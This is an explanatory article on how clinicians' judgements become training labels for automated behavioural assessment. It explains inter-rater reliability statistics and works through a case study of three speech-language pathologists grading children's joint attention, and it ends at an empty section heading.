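# Clinicians' judgements as ground truth for automated behavioural assessment

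## How a clinician's judgement becomes a label

Automated behavioural assessment uses software to score how a person behaves, usually from video, audio or a transcript. The software may score a child's attention to a task, a patient's engagement in therapy or the severity of a symptom in an interview. Most such software learns from examples that people, often clinicians or other trained raters, have already scored, and developers treat those scores as the correct answers. How far this is justified depends on how the raters arrived at their scores.

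Suppose a clinician watches a ten-minute recording of a two-year-old at play with her father. For about twenty seconds the girl pushes a toy car back and forth. Her father makes an engine noise. She stops for perhaps a second, does not look up, and goes on pushing. The clinician has to say whether she was engaged. Seese, Matar and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing joint engagement in autism*, sorted play of this kind into six states, two of which could fit. The girl was "object engaged" if she took no notice of her father, but in "supported joint engagement" if her pause meant that she was aware of him and of a game they shared. Supported joint engagement counts towards the study's main measure, the total time that child and caregiver spend jointly engaged.

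An observation is a report of what can be seen or heard, such as that the girl paused. A judgement is a conclusion about what the behaviour amounts to, such as that she was jointly engaged. Engagement is a construct, a quality that people infer from behaviour and cannot measure directly. The label is the category or score that the clinician finally enters for those twenty seconds.

### Why developers turn to clinicians

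No laboratory test can verify a clinician's judgement of behaviour, even when that judgement is a formal diagnosis of autism. *Screening for Autism Spectrum Disorder*, from the US public health agency CDC, explains that doctors rely on developmental history and behaviour because there is no blood test or other medical test for autism. *Artificial intelligence for detecting autism spectrum disorder* (Wang, Luo and Wen, 2026) adds that no single biomarker or brain scan can confirm it. A diagnosis draws on interviews, caregivers' reports and standardised instruments as well as observation, whereas a judgement about twenty seconds of play is based on little more than that clip. Research on emotion has the same difficulty. *Knowing Your Annotator* (Barthet, Trivedi and colleagues, 2023) points out that the only available truth about a feeling on a recording comes from the people who rate it.

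Clinicians are the obvious source of labels because they have seen many children, know what is ordinary at a given age, and make the judgements that the software would supplement or replace. They are also scarce, which researchers at HBKU, a university in Qatar, give as their reason for automating the scoring of children's play. The established schemes require trained raters to work through hours of video by hand.

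Researchers in several fields use clinicians' labels for the same reason. In autism, *Fine-tuning a multimodal large language model for clinician-grade autism behavioral scoring* (2026) adapts a model that accepts video as well as text to score short home recordings. For ADHD, *Attention deficit hyperactivity disorder assessment through objective measures* tests whether body movement on video can distinguish children diagnosed through a psychiatric interview from children without the diagnosis. In speech and language therapy, Shi and Choo (2025), in *Towards Aligning Multimodal LLMs with Human Experts*, compared a model with three speech–language pathologists on joint attention, which is shared attention between a child and a partner. In rehabilitation, Abedi, Safa and colleagues (2025), in *OPEN*, built a dataset on cardiac patients' engagement during online classes. In psychiatry, *Using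 Large Language Models to Measure Symptom Severity* (2025) applies language models to interviews with people at high risk of schizophrenia.

### The choices on the way to a label

Somebody first has to define the construct. *Bringing the Laboratory Home*, a study of assessment by video link, counted a child as engaged when the child was touching or looking at the test materials or the caregiver. By that rule, the girl with the car is engaged throughout, even during her pause, provided that the car is one of the test materials. *Engagement Estimation in Human-Robot and Human-Human Interactions across Domain, Age and Culture* (2026) includes recordings of children's free play with two sets of labels, one for engagement in the task and one for social engagement. Her twenty seconds might be labelled "goal-oriented" in the first set and "solitary" in the second. Neither definition is mistaken,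 but models trained on them would measure different things. Such differences are common. Abedi and colleagues cite a review of 31 datasets on student engagement, which found that definitions of engagement varied considerably and that only a few datasets used a validated instrument.

The available recording can narrow a definition further. In the rehabilitation literature, engagement has emotional, behavioural and cognitive parts. The raters for *OPEN* had only silent video, which cannot show how hard a patient is thinking, so they rated only the emotional and behavioural parts. A fixed rule then converted their ratings into a final label of "Not-Engaged" if the patient was off task, or on task but bored, and "Engaged" otherwise.

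The scale matters as much as the definition. *Exploring Speaker-Aware Engagement Modeling for Children with Autism Spectrum Disorder* (2026) labels every video frame one or zero. The trial plan in *Social COmmunication Program supported by E-health (SCOPE) for infants and toddlers* instead uses a seven-point rating for a whole play session. A four means that the child is jointly engaged for about half of the session, in several brief episodes or a few longer ones. A child who plays with her father for six minutes and then wanders off can therefore receive the same rating as a child who joins in and stops repeatedly throughout the session. Merging categories also hides differences, and it can make a model look better. In *Position*, Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026) describe how researchers sorted images of the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain and obtained a model with 74% accuracy.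 When they regrouped the same pixels into five broader classes, a new model reached 92%. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether anyone needed the finer distinctions.

The next step is to divide the recording into units. Some raters mark when a state begins and ends. Raters for *Joint engagement and early language abilities in young children with Down syndrome* looked for a "breakpoint" in the interaction and replayed the video until they were satisfied they had found it. A state had to last at least three seconds, a minimum that Seese and colleagues also used. The girl's pause is too short to count as a state under this rule, so it can only be evidence about the state around it. Other projects use fixed intervals. Raters in *Bringing the Laboratory Home* judged a still image every five seconds, and a still image cannot show a pause.

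Figures published by Abedi and colleagues show how much dividing recordings into units can affect the labels. Their raters marked changes of state to the second, and the team then divided the recordings into units of equal length. Patients often changed state within a few seconds, so a 30-second unit could contain several states, and the team tried two rules for choosing one. The first rule chose the most frequent state in the unit, while the second labelled the whole unit off task if it contained a single off-task moment. Applied to the same marks, the first rule gave 1,586 "Not-Engaged" units out of 3,787 and the second gave 2,544, so the label of about one unit in four depended on the rule.

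A rating depends on what raters perceive, what they know and how they have trained. Raters who watch without sound miss the father's engine noise and see nothing notable in the girl's pause. Knowing the diagnosis can also bias a rating. The specialists who rated movement disorders for *Simultaneous hyperkinetic movement disorders phenotyping* (2026) could not see one another's scores, but some disorders are recognisable on video, and the paper describes this as a possible source of bias. Training usually aims to make raters agree. Seese and colleagues required their raters, who were graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and research staff, to reach 90% reliability before they began. In *Interpretability by design using computer vision for behavioral sensing*, Frumosu, Lønfeldt and colleagues (2022) had two mental health professionals score psychiatric interviews with young people and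 discuss their scores after each batch, so that their standards would not drift. Such discussion keeps scoring consistent, but it also means that the later scores are not wholly independent of each other.

Raters can agree less about an observation than about a judgement when the observation is hard to make. The two professionals in the study by Frumosu and colleagues agreed less often about gaze than about any of the other six qualities they scored, including anxiety. The camera's position varied between recordings and the interviewer was often out of shot, which makes it difficult to tell whom a child is looking at.

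Researchers also choose, less visibly, how to label the units that nobody marked. Shi and Choo asked their pathologists to mark stretches of strong or poor joint attention, and every unmarked unit became "moderate" by default. In *Exploring Speaker-Aware Engagement Modeling for Children with Autism Spectrum Disorder*, the annotation rules list the behaviours that count as engaged and place all others under "disengaged". Defaults like these save a great deal of work, but they make a unit that a rater considered and found middling indistinguishable from one that the rater passed over or could not decide about.

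The alternative is to record doubt and set the doubtful material aside. Raters of the movement videos could enter "uncertain", and the developers then excluded that unit from training for that disorder. *Autistic preschoolers' engagement and language use* leaves out moments in which the child was crying or off screen. This is more transparent than using a default label, but it changes the material. A crying child is probably not engaged in play, and a model trained without such moments may do badly in a clinic where children cry. If the record no longer shows the doubt, later users cannot recover it. Högberg and colleagues describe a widely used mushroom dataset whose makers labelled species of unknown edibility "poisonous", so users can no longer tell which species those were.

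When several raters have scored the same unit, developers generally want a single label, and they commonly use the majority label, the one that more than half of the raters chose. Often, though, most units have only one rater. For *SocialMirror* (2026), a project on the behaviour of adults with intellectual and developmental disabilities, one researcher labelled all the videos and a second labelled a random 20% as a check. Frumosu and colleagues used 74 clips, 60 of which had a single rater. Terms such as "expert-labelled" can describe any of these arrangements.

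### The same labels as lesson and exam

The finished labels are used in supervised learning, the method behind most of these systems. A developer assembles many pairs of an input *x*, such as five seconds of video, and its label *y*. The model is a function *f* with many adjustable values. For each *x* it produces a prediction *f(x)*, and a procedure measures how far the prediction is from *y* and adjusts the values slightly to reduce the difference. After many repetitions, the predictions come close to the labels. The developer then tests the model on pairs not used in training and counts how often *f(x)* matches *y*. Large language models can work from instructions alone, without this training, but their prompts often include labelled examples. In *Using Large Language Models to Measure Symptom Severity*, adding earlier interviews with their scores improved the results substantially.

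Splitting the pairs into a training set and a test set does not change the labels, but how they are split determines what the test measures. The 21 hours of video in *Exploring Speaker-Aware Engagement Modeling for Children with Autism Spectrum Disorder* come from only seven children. If a developer split such material at random by frame, the same child in the same room would appear in both sets, and a model could do well by recognising the child. Splitting it by child gives a harder and more useful test of how the model performs on someone new. For this reason, Wang and colleagues excluded from their review studies that counted images or segments of a signal as though each were a separate person.

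Even with a careful split, the model is trained and tested on the label *y*, never on the construct itself. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools* describes this double role, in which the data used to train the algorithm also become the standard for measuring its accuracy. Shi and Choo likewise used their pathologists' labels for both purposes. The test therefore cannot detect any peculiarity of the labelling, because it is present on both sides of the split. A developer could train and test one model under the stricter of the two rules in *OPEN* and another under the more lenient one. Both models could score highly while disagreeing on a quarter of the units.

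### What the label can claim

Developers use "ground truth" to mean the labels they treat as correct. Högberg and colleagues trace the term to remote sensing, where one definition confines it to direct measurement on the ground, as opposed to the interpretation of data gathered from a distance. A clinician's label for a recording is an interpretation of that second kind, so calling it ground truth overstates how direct it is. Högberg and colleagues argue that every ground truth is the product of human choices and that other choices would have produced a different one. The steps above support this as a description, but it does not follow that all ground truths are equally good.

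Medicine uses the more modest term "reference standard". *STARD 2015*, a guideline for reporting studies of diagnostic tests, defines this as the best available method for establishing whether a patient has the condition, and reserves "gold standard" for a reference standard without error (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015). Writers on automated assessment use "gold standard" more loosely. *ADAPTS* (2026) applies it to the interview scales with which clinicians rate depression and anxiety, and Barthet and colleagues apply it to the median of several raters' scores. Both may be the best method available, but neither is free of error.

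Such a standard can lack reliability or validity. Reliability is how consistently different raters, or one rater on two occasions, give the same case the same label. Validity is how well the label measures the construct it names. A scheme can be reliable without being valid. For example, two raters will seldom disagree about whether a child is touching a toy, but both may be wrong to call it engagement. Reliability is also much easier to check, since it takes only a second rater or a second viewing, whereas validity requires evidence from outside the ratings, such as the physiological measures that Barthet and colleagues mention. Poor reliability is still evidence against validity. If one clinician labels the girl's twenty seconds "object engaged" and another labels them "supported joint engagement", either one has misjudged her or they mean different things by the terms.

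## How agreement between raters is measured

To measure inter-rater reliability, researchers ask two or more raters to label the same cases independently, then summarise the comparison as a single number using one of several statistics. Ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark, in *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability*, point out that the same ratings can be described as anything from "poor" to "almost perfect", depending on the coefficient. Researchers can also use most of these statistics to measure intra-rater reliability, by comparing one rater's labels from two viewings of the same cases.

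### Percentage agreement and Cohen's kappa

Percentage agreement is the number of cases to which the raters gave the same label, divided by the number of all cases. It suits any set of categories and measures how often the raters coincide. Suppose that clinicians A and B watch the same 20 clips and label each one "engaged" or "not engaged":

| | B: engaged | B: not engaged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
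| **A: engaged** | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| **A: not engaged** | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| **Total** | 13 | 7 | 20 |

A and B agree on 12 + 4 = 16 clips, or 80%, but they would have agreed on many clips by chance. A labelled 75% of the clips "engaged" and B labelled 65%. If both had assigned labels at random in those proportions, they would have agreed on "engaged" for 0.75 × 0.65 = 0.4875 of the clips and on "not engaged" for 0.25 × 0.35 = 0.0875, a total of 0.575.

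Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. With *p*ₒ for the observed agreement and *p*ₑ for the agreement expected by chance, the formula is:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

For the table, κ = (0.80 − 0.575) / (1 − 0.575) = 0.53. The clinicians achieved slightly more than half of the agreement possible beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, and a negative value means less. The statistic suits two raters who sort the same cases into unordered categories.

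Chance agreement is higher when one category is much more common than the others. Suppose the clinicians label 20 other clips, from sessions in which almost every child was engaged. Both label the same 16 clips "engaged". They disagree on the other four, with each clinician labelling a different two "not engaged". They still agree on 80% of the clips, but each has now used "engaged" for 90% of them, so chance agreement is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82 and kappa is −0.11. These labels are unsuitable for training software to detect when a child is not engaged, because the clinicians did not agree on any "not engaged" clip.

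The reliability figures in *SocialMirror* have this pattern. Its two researchers marked in short intervals of video whether a behaviour was present. For the behaviour of individuals, such as a closed posture or repetitive movement, raw agreement was 0.833 but kappa was only 0.313. Rearranging the formula gives the chance agreement that these two figures imply:

*p*ₑ = (*p*ₒ − κ) / (1 − κ) = (0.833 − 0.313) / (1 − 0.313) ≈ 0.76

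Two raters will agree about 76% of the time by chance if each gives the same one of two answers about 86% of the time. That leaves 24 percentage points for agreement beyond chance, and the researchers achieved fewer than eight of them.

The project also reports an overall kappa of 0.804, although the highest kappa for any of the four groups of labels was 0.579. The overall figure comes from pooling all the decisions and, as *SocialMirror* notes, is not an average of the four. Since the raters agreed 84% of the time, a kappa of 0.804 implies chance agreement of only 18%. Raters with that level of agreement who choose only between "present" and "absent" cannot have chance agreement much below 50%, so the pooled calculation must have used more than two categories. A reader who saw only the overall kappa would think the labels far more reliable than they are for any one kind of behaviour.

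Raw agreement alone doesn't show how much of the agreement is due to chance. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 chatbot replies to people in serious mental distress. The clinicians agreed 71–77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable, which the company calls "fair" reliability. It gives no figure corrected for chance, such as kappa. If all the clinicians approve of the same share of replies, 77% agreement gives a kappa of 0.54 when that share is half and 0.28 when it is four fifths. At 71% agreement, kappa is 0.42 and 0.09 respectively. The published range is therefore compatible with both almost no reliability and moderate reliability.

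Kappa has critics too, because its chance term describes raters who assign labels at random, which clinicians do not do, and because equally skilled raters can receive very different values. Suppose two raters each label 95% of clips correctly, whichever category the clip belongs to, and make their errors independently. They agree on 90.5% of clips. If half the children are disengaged, kappa is 0.81, but if only one child in twenty is, it falls to 0.45. The drop reflects a real problem, although some statisticians conclude that kappa penalises rare categories too heavily. When one child in twenty is disengaged, half of the clips that each rater labels "disengaged" show an engaged child, so these clips would give a developer a poor set of examples of disengagement. The best remedy is to publish the full table of counts, from which readers can calculate raw agreement and kappa and see which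 category caused the problem.

### More than two raters, and ratings on a scale

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to any fixed number of raters per case, who need not be the same people each time. It measures how often two raters of the same case agree, beyond what chance would produce. If *m* raters label a case and *n*ⱼ of them choose category *j*, the agreement on that case is the share of pairs of raters who match:

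*P* = Σ *n*ⱼ(*n*ⱼ − 1) / (*m*(*m* − 1))

*P* is the share of rater pairs that agree on a case, and its average over all cases replaces *p*ₒ in Cohen's formula. Chance agreement is the sum of the squares of each category's share of all ratings. When three clinicians split two to one, the clip has a clear majority label, but only one of the three possible pairs agrees, so *P* is 1/3.

In the table of 20 clips, "engaged" makes up 28 of the 40 labels, or 70%. Chance agreement is therefore 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58, and Fleiss' kappa is 0.52, almost the same as Cohen's. The two values differ more when raters use a category at different rates, because Cohen's formula calculates chance agreement from each rater's own category frequencies, while Fleiss' formula uses the frequencies pooled across raters.

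When nearly all ratings fall into one category, raters can agree almost every time and still have a kappa close to zero. In *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, eight raters applied a checklist to 20 extracts from medical records. On one item they agreed 97% of the time, yet Fleiss' kappa was 0.027. On five other items, all the raters gave the same answer every time, so kappa became zero divided by zero and could not be calculated. The perfect agreement on those five items does not show whether the raters could recognise an exception, because the extracts contained none.

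Neither kappa takes account of how far apart two ratings are. On a seven-point scale of engagement, a 3 against a 4 counts as heavily as a 1 against a 7. A weighted version of Cohen's kappa gives larger disagreements more weight, and Krippendorff's alpha does the same for any number of raters. Alpha compares two kinds of disagreement:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

*D*ₒ is the average difference between two ratings of the same case, and *D*ₑ is the average difference between two ratings drawn at random from the whole pool. For unordered categories, the difference is 0 if the labels match and 1 if they do not. For numerical scores, it is usually the squared distance between them. Alpha can be used with unordered, ordered and numerical ratings, even when some raters skipped some cases. It measures how interchangeable the raters are, or how little it matters who rated which case. In the table of 20 clips,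 *D*ₒ is 0.20. Two labels drawn at random from the pool differ with probability 2 × 28 × 12 / (40 × 39) = 0.431, which is *D*ₑ, so alpha is 1 − 0.20/0.431 = 0.54.

Alpha can also fall below zero just because one rater is stricter than another, so a negative value does not show that the raters see cases in opposite ways. Suppose one clinician gives every child a 4 and another gives every child a 2. The squared difference within each case is always 4. About half of all random pairs drawn from the pooled ratings are identical, so *D*ₑ is only slightly more than 2. For *N* cases, alpha is −1 + 1/*N*, which for 20 children is −0.95, even though neither clinician has ranked any child above another. Cohen's kappa for the same ratings, treated as categories, is 0, because it calculates expected agreement from each clinician's own distribution of ratings.

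With only three children, the clinician who always gives 4 and the one who always gives 2 have an alpha of −0.67. Two others who score the same three children in opposite order, 1, 2, 3 and 3, 2, 1, also have an alpha of −0.67. A short conversation about what a 4 means might reconcile the first pair, but the second pair disagree about which child was most engaged. Distinguishing the two cases requires the individual scores, or at least each rater's average.

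### The intraclass correlation coefficient

For numerical scores, clinical researchers most often use the intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC. It measures what share of the variation in the scores comes from differences between the cases, as opposed to differences between the raters. If every rater scores every case, researchers can split the variance of the scores into three parts: *C*, the variance between cases; *R*, the variance between raters, some of whom are stricter than others; and *E*, the remainder, which includes one rater's particular reaction to one child as well as plain error. The coefficient has two main forms:

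ICC for agreement = *C* / (*C* + *R* + *E*)

ICC for consistency = *C* / (*C* + *E*)

Suppose a strict clinician scores three children 1, 2 and 3, and a lenient one scores them 3, 4 and 5. The variance between children is 1, the variance between the two clinicians' averages is 2, and *E* is 0. The ICC for consistency is therefore a perfect 1, while the ICC for agreement is 1/3. Krippendorff's alpha for the same scores is 0. Agreement matters if a clinic offers extra support to every child who scores below 3, because the strict clinician refers two children and the lenient one refers none. Consistency is enough if a researcher only wants to know which child was most engaged, because both clinicians rank the children in the same order.

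Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend that researchers calculate both the consistency and the agreement intraclass correlation coefficients (ICCs), because a consistency ICC above the agreement ICC reveals a systematic difference between raters. Both can be calculated from the same data.

The ICC also depends on how much the children in the study vary. If *R* and *E* sum to 1 and the variance among the children is 3, the agreement ICC is 0.75. If the same raters score children with similar difficulties, whose variance is only 0.5, and *R* and *E* are unchanged, the ICC falls to 0.33. Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, list a lack of variety among the subjects as one possible reason for a low value. This lowers the ICC much as a dominant category lowers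 kappa. An ICC from a mixed group of children may therefore be higher than the same raters would achieve in a specialist clinic, where the children are more alike.

### What averaging several raters can do

Researchers can reduce the influence of individual raters by averaging their scores. The average of *k* independent ratings has only 1/*k* of the rater-related variance of a single rating, so the ICC for the average is *C* / (*C* + (*R* + *E*)/*k*), or the same without *R* for consistency. The Spearman–Brown formula expresses this in terms of the single-rater ICC, *r*:

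ICC of the average = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

If the ICC for a single rater is 0.30, the ICC for averaged ratings is 0.56 with three raters (0.90/1.60) and 0.75 with seven (2.10/2.80). Each additional rater raises it by less. Reaching 0.90 would take 21 raters, and few projects could afford to have that many clinicians rate every clip.

The single-rater ICC describes the reliability of one rater's scores, while the average-rater ICC describes the reliability of scores averaged across raters. Ten Hove and colleagues advise choosing between them according to how people will use the ratings later. Their example is an instrument for scoring the communication skills of clinicians in training. Two raters scored each trainee in the validation study, but in practice one rater will score each trainee against a fixed standard, so the single-rater ICC for agreement is the appropriate one. It is also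 appropriate when a second rater checks only a sample of the videos, because most of the labels then come from one rater and the average-rater ICC would overstate their reliability.

The Spearman–Brown formula assumes that the raters' errors are independent. Averaging reduces independent errors but not errors that all the raters share. Clinicians who trained at the same centre might all read a child's quiet concentration as withdrawal, and the ICC cannot distinguish a shared error like this from a real difference between children. Suppose that the single-rater ICC of 0.30 consists of 0.20 from real differences in engagement and 0.10 from a shared misreading. The formula still gives 0.75 for seven raters, but real engagement would account for only half of the variance in their average, and adding more raters could not raise that share above two thirds.

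Calibration sessions, in which raters discuss their scores, also make those scores less independent. Ten Hove and colleagues regard the sessions as useful for finding where raters differ, but argue that an ICC calculated from scores settled through discussion no longer measures reliability. It measures agreement after discussion, whereas a user of the labels usually needs to know what another clinician would have decided alone.

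### Thresholds, and whether the raters are right

Researchers often translate a coefficient into a word such as "moderate" or "excellent". Landis and Koch published the best-known scale for kappa in 1977 and based it on their own opinion. Joseph Fleiss proposed different bands for kappa, and Klaus Krippendorff set stricter limits for alpha. Cicchetti suggested bands for the ICC in 1994 that are more generous than those of Koo and Li.

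| Proposed by | Statistic | Bands |
|---|---|---|
| Landis and Koch | Kappa | from 0 slight, above 0.20 fair, above 0.40 moderate, above 0.60 substantial, above 0.80 almost perfect |
| Fleiss | Kappa | below 0.40 poor, 0.40–0.75 fair to good, above 0.75 excellent |
| Krippendorff | Alpha | below 0.667 discard, 0.667–0.80 tentative conclusions only, 0.80 or more reliable |
| Cicchetti | ICC | below 0.40 poor, 0.40–0.59 fair, 0.60–0.74 good, 0.75 or more excellent |
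| Koo and Li | ICC | below 0.5 poor, 0.5–0.75 moderate, 0.75–0.9 good, above 0.9 excellent |

The kappa of 0.313 in *SocialMirror* is "fair" on the first scale and "poor" on the second. The 20 clips in the worked example have a kappa that Landis and Koch would call "moderate", but anyone who followed Krippendorff would discard them. An ICC of 0.45 is "fair" by Cicchetti's guidelines and "poor" by those of Koo and Li, who stress that there are no standard values for acceptable reliability.

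No fixed threshold could suit every study, since the coefficients also depend on the number of categories. Suppose two raters are each right 85% of the time, make independent and random errors, and see every category equally often. Their kappa is 0.49 with two categories and 0.69 with ten. On Landis and Koch's scale, their agreement would rise from "moderate" to "substantial" though their accuracy had not changed. A small sample adds further uncertainty. Koo and Li give the example of three raters and 30 subjects with an ICC of 0.932 and a 95% confidence interval from 0.879 to 0.965. Based on the interval, they would call the reliability "good to excellent", though the single figure suggests "excellent". A sensible minimum depends on how serious the consequences of a mistake would be. More disagreement is acceptable in labels for a rough comparison of two groups than in labels for software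 that decides which children see a specialist.

Even a coefficient near 1 shows only that the labels are reliable, not that they are correct. Disagreement, however, limits how accurate the raters can be. If there are two categories and every clip has a correct label, exactly one of two clinicians is wrong whenever they disagree. If they disagree on 20% of clips, their average accuracy therefore cannot exceed 90%. It could be as low as 10%, because they could both be wrong about every clip on which they agree.

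Barthet and colleagues tested raters against a known answer by asking ten researchers and ten paid online workers to turn a mouse wheel as the pitch of a tone rose and fell in a programmed pattern. Among the online workers, Cronbach's alpha, which is equivalent to a consistency ICC for the average of all the raters, was 0.97, while Krippendorff's alpha was −0.13 and Cohen's kappa was 0.00. On a measure that compares only the direction of each change, the online workers scored −0.34 and the researchers 0.20, which means that the workers matched the true direction about a third of the time and the researchers about 60% of the time. Cronbach's alpha for the researchers was 0.99, so the two groups would have seemed almost equally good on that measure alone.

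## Observation and judgement: three speech-language pathologists rate joint attention

Shi and Choo collected the grades that three speech-language pathologists gave to the same videos, along with their reasons, so the study shows what kinds of disagreement can produce a low agreement coefficient. They then tested whether language models could describe the behaviour in the videos and reproduce the grades.

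### A construct that includes awareness

In joint attention, two people attend to the same thing and each is aware that the other is doing so. Asia Research News' *AI can observe child behaviour*, an account of the study for a general audience, gives the example of a child who looks at a toy, glances at a parent and looks back at the toy. Qaraqe, Varghese and colleagues write in *Joint attention in autism* (2026) that most children develop this ability between 9 and 12 months of age. They distinguish responding to joint attention, such as by following an adult's gaze, from initiating it, such as by pointing to show an adult something.

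A camera can record glances but not whether two people are aware of sharing attention, and researchers differ over how much visible evidence to require. Graham, Buryn-Weitzel and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting joint attention events in mother-infant dyads*, collected the definitions used in studies published between 2000 and 2018. Some studies required only that both people look at the same object at the same time. Others required the child to divide attention between object and partner, acknowledge the partner's part in the exchange and communicate. *The Developmental Origins of Joint Attention* points out that the choice of definition affects even basic findings, such as the age at which joint attention first appears. Clinicians also have no standard schedule for assessing joint attention, and Qaraqe and colleagues advise them to choose methods that suit the child.

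### Three clinicians and 638 segments

Shi and Choo took 25 videos from YouTube, lasting from 30 seconds to 12 minutes. Sixteen of them showed children aged four to six. The three pathologists had worked with children for 7, 9 and 23 years, and all had trained in the Hanen and DIR Floortime programmes, which teach adults to support a child's communication. Before they saw the videos, each explained in an interview what she looks for:

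| | Joint attention is | Strong when | Poor when |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Clinician 1** | shared focus and intent | the child refers back and forth and shares an interest | the child does not acknowledge the other person |
| **Clinician 2** | shared gaze, with awareness of the other's attention | the child shifts gaze and alternates eye contact | the child does not respond with gaze or ignores invitations to share |
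| **Clinician 3** | a shared emotional and cognitive moment | the child responds emotionally and coordinates with the adult | the child stays disengaged despite cues |

These criteria overlap, and the clinicians also agreed on points that the table does not show. All three expected less explicit signals from younger children. They also expected joint attention to come and go during play, which Clinician 3 compared to a temperature bar that rises and falls. A few poor moments did not worry them if the session as a whole was well balanced. But the criteria can lead to different judgements of the same moment. If a girl pauses at her father's engine noise without looking up, Clinician 2 has no gaze to assess, while Clinician 3 might accept the pause as a response.

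Each clinician then watched all the videos alone, marked the start and end of every stretch in which the child's joint attention was strong or poor, and briefly explained each mark. The annotation tool had no mark for "moderate". Shi and Choo gave that grade to everything the clinicians left unmarked. They cut the videos into five-second segments and transferred each mark to the segments it overlapped, which produced 638 segments, each with one grade from each of the three clinicians.

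The protocol allowed 80 minutes for the whole annotation task, and the 638 five-second segments add up to about 53 minutes of video. After watching them all once, a clinician had less than half an hour to replay passages, set the marks and write her explanations. She therefore probably never considered some of the "Moderate" segments closely.

### One segment, three grades

Krippendorff's alpha for the three clinicians was 0.19, far below 0.667, the level under which Krippendorff would discard the data. It was 0.31 for Clinicians 1 and 2, and 0.15 and 0.11 for the two pairs that included Clinician 3. If the calculation treated the grades as unordered categories, an alpha of 0.19 means that two clinicians gave a segment the same grade about 62% of the time, compared with 53% expected by chance.

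In one segment, a child sits on the floor with a toy aeroplane and says, "I want to go to the Bahamas. Fly there now." The child never looks at the parent. Clinician 3 graded the segment Strong because the child's words and movements showed an intention to communicate. Clinician 2 graded it Poor because the child did not visually coordinate with the parent. Clinician 1 graded it Moderate. Nothing in these explanations suggests that the clinicians saw different events. The grade depends on whether the child's speech counts for more than not looking at the parent.

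Neither Clinician 2 nor Clinician 3 was consistently the stricter rater. In another video, a child silently points to a toy lion. Clinician 2 graded this Strong, citing the child's gaze and pointing together, and Clinician 3 graded it Poor because the gesture seemed mechanical. Clinician 3 may have been right about the gesture, since the video is titled "ABA Therapy – Learning about Animals". Applied behaviour analysis (ABA) often teaches through repeated prompts, and a child who has just been asked to find the lion might point without wishing to share anything. But pointing is usually a social act even without eye contact to confirm it. *Gaze facilitates responsivity during hand coordinated joint attention* describes an experimental task in which pairs of participants who could point made eye contact beforehand on only about 4% of trials.

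The totals confirm that strictness is not the main difference between these two clinicians:

| | Strong | Moderate | Poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Clinician 1** | 155 | 472 | 11 |
| **Clinician 2** | 195 | 392 | 51 |
| **Clinician 3** | 150 | 437 | 51 |
| **Majority label** | 136 | 469 | 10 |

Clinicians 2 and 3 each graded 51 segments Poor, but they agreed on at most ten of them, because only ten segments received that grade from two or more clinicians. If each had assigned those 51 grades at random, they would have agreed on about four. Because both gave the grade equally often, correcting for how harshly each clinician grades would do almost nothing to reconcile their ratings.

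Some of the measured disagreement may be about timing. If one clinician marks a child's glance and another marks the whole exchange around it, they can hold the same view of the child but will appear to disagree in the five-second segments at the edges of the exchange. In the group's earlier pilot, *Towards Multimodal Large-Language Models for Parent-Child Interaction* (Shi, Le and Choo, 2025), two clinicians marked 26 videos in the same way. One clinician's Strong stretches lasted 5.2 seconds on average and the other's 14.9. However, timing cannot explain the disagreement over the toy aeroplane, where two clinicians chose opposite ends of the scale for the same five seconds.

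### What remained after the vote

Shi and Choo used the grade that at least two of the three clinicians had given as a segment's label, and dropped the 23 segments that had no majority. This left 615 segments: 136 Strong, 469 Moderate and 10 Poor. With three possible grades, each dropped segment, including the toy aeroplane and toy lion, must have received one Strong, one Moderate and one Poor. A test on the remaining 615 therefore cannot show how a model handles the segments on which the clinicians disagreed most.

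The vote also removed most of the 113 Poor grades the clinicians gave. Only ten segments received more than one Poor grade, so the grades cover between 93 and 102 segments. Of these, 10 kept the label Poor and 23 left the dataset. The remaining 60 to 69 became Moderate or Strong, although one clinician had marked each of them as Poor and explained why. Those that became Moderate did so because the other two clinicians had left them unmarked on the timeline.

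This leaves ten Poor segments, too few to train or test a model on. The removal could be defended as discarding unreliable grades, since Clinician 1 used Poor for only 11 segments and a grade that only one of three experts supports might well be a mistake. But Poor is also the grade with the most clinical importance. Difficulties with joint attention, often visible in the first year of life, strongly predict a later diagnosis of autism, according to *Using eye tracking to explore the relationship between autism traits, joint attention*. The review by Qaraqe and colleagues includes a study of 26 autistic children in which more than half made few or no attempts to initiate joint attention. A tool meant to direct families to a specialist has to detect when joint attention is missing. One of Shi and Choo's clinicians told them that detecting poor joint attention often matters more in practice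 than detecting strong joint attention.

All three clinicians said that a single poor segment means little, but taking the majority label also changes the overall balance of a session. Clinicians 2 and 3 each graded 8% of all segments Poor, whereas the majority label is Poor for 1.6%. A summary of a child's play based on the majority label would show about a fifth as much poor joint attention as either of those clinicians reported.

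In the pilot, Shi and colleagues used a stricter rule, keeping only the stretches of video that both clinicians had marked the same way, and got similar results. One clinician had marked about 9 minutes and the other about 17, and they agreed on about 4. Of the 62 agreed stretches, 58 were Strong and 4 were Poor. When asked to find these stretches, the language models GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash located about 2% of the Strong ones and none of the Poor ones.

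Those figures partly reflect the matching rule. Even at the most lenient threshold, the overlap between a model's proposed stretch of time and an agreed one had to be at least 30% of the time the two covered together. The agreed Strong stretches lasted only 3.7 seconds on average, because they included only the parts that both clinicians had marked. One of the clinicians typically marked 14.9 seconds at a time, which would have overlapped an average agreed stretch by at most 25% on the same measure, so her own annotations could have failed the test.

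### The model's observations and grades

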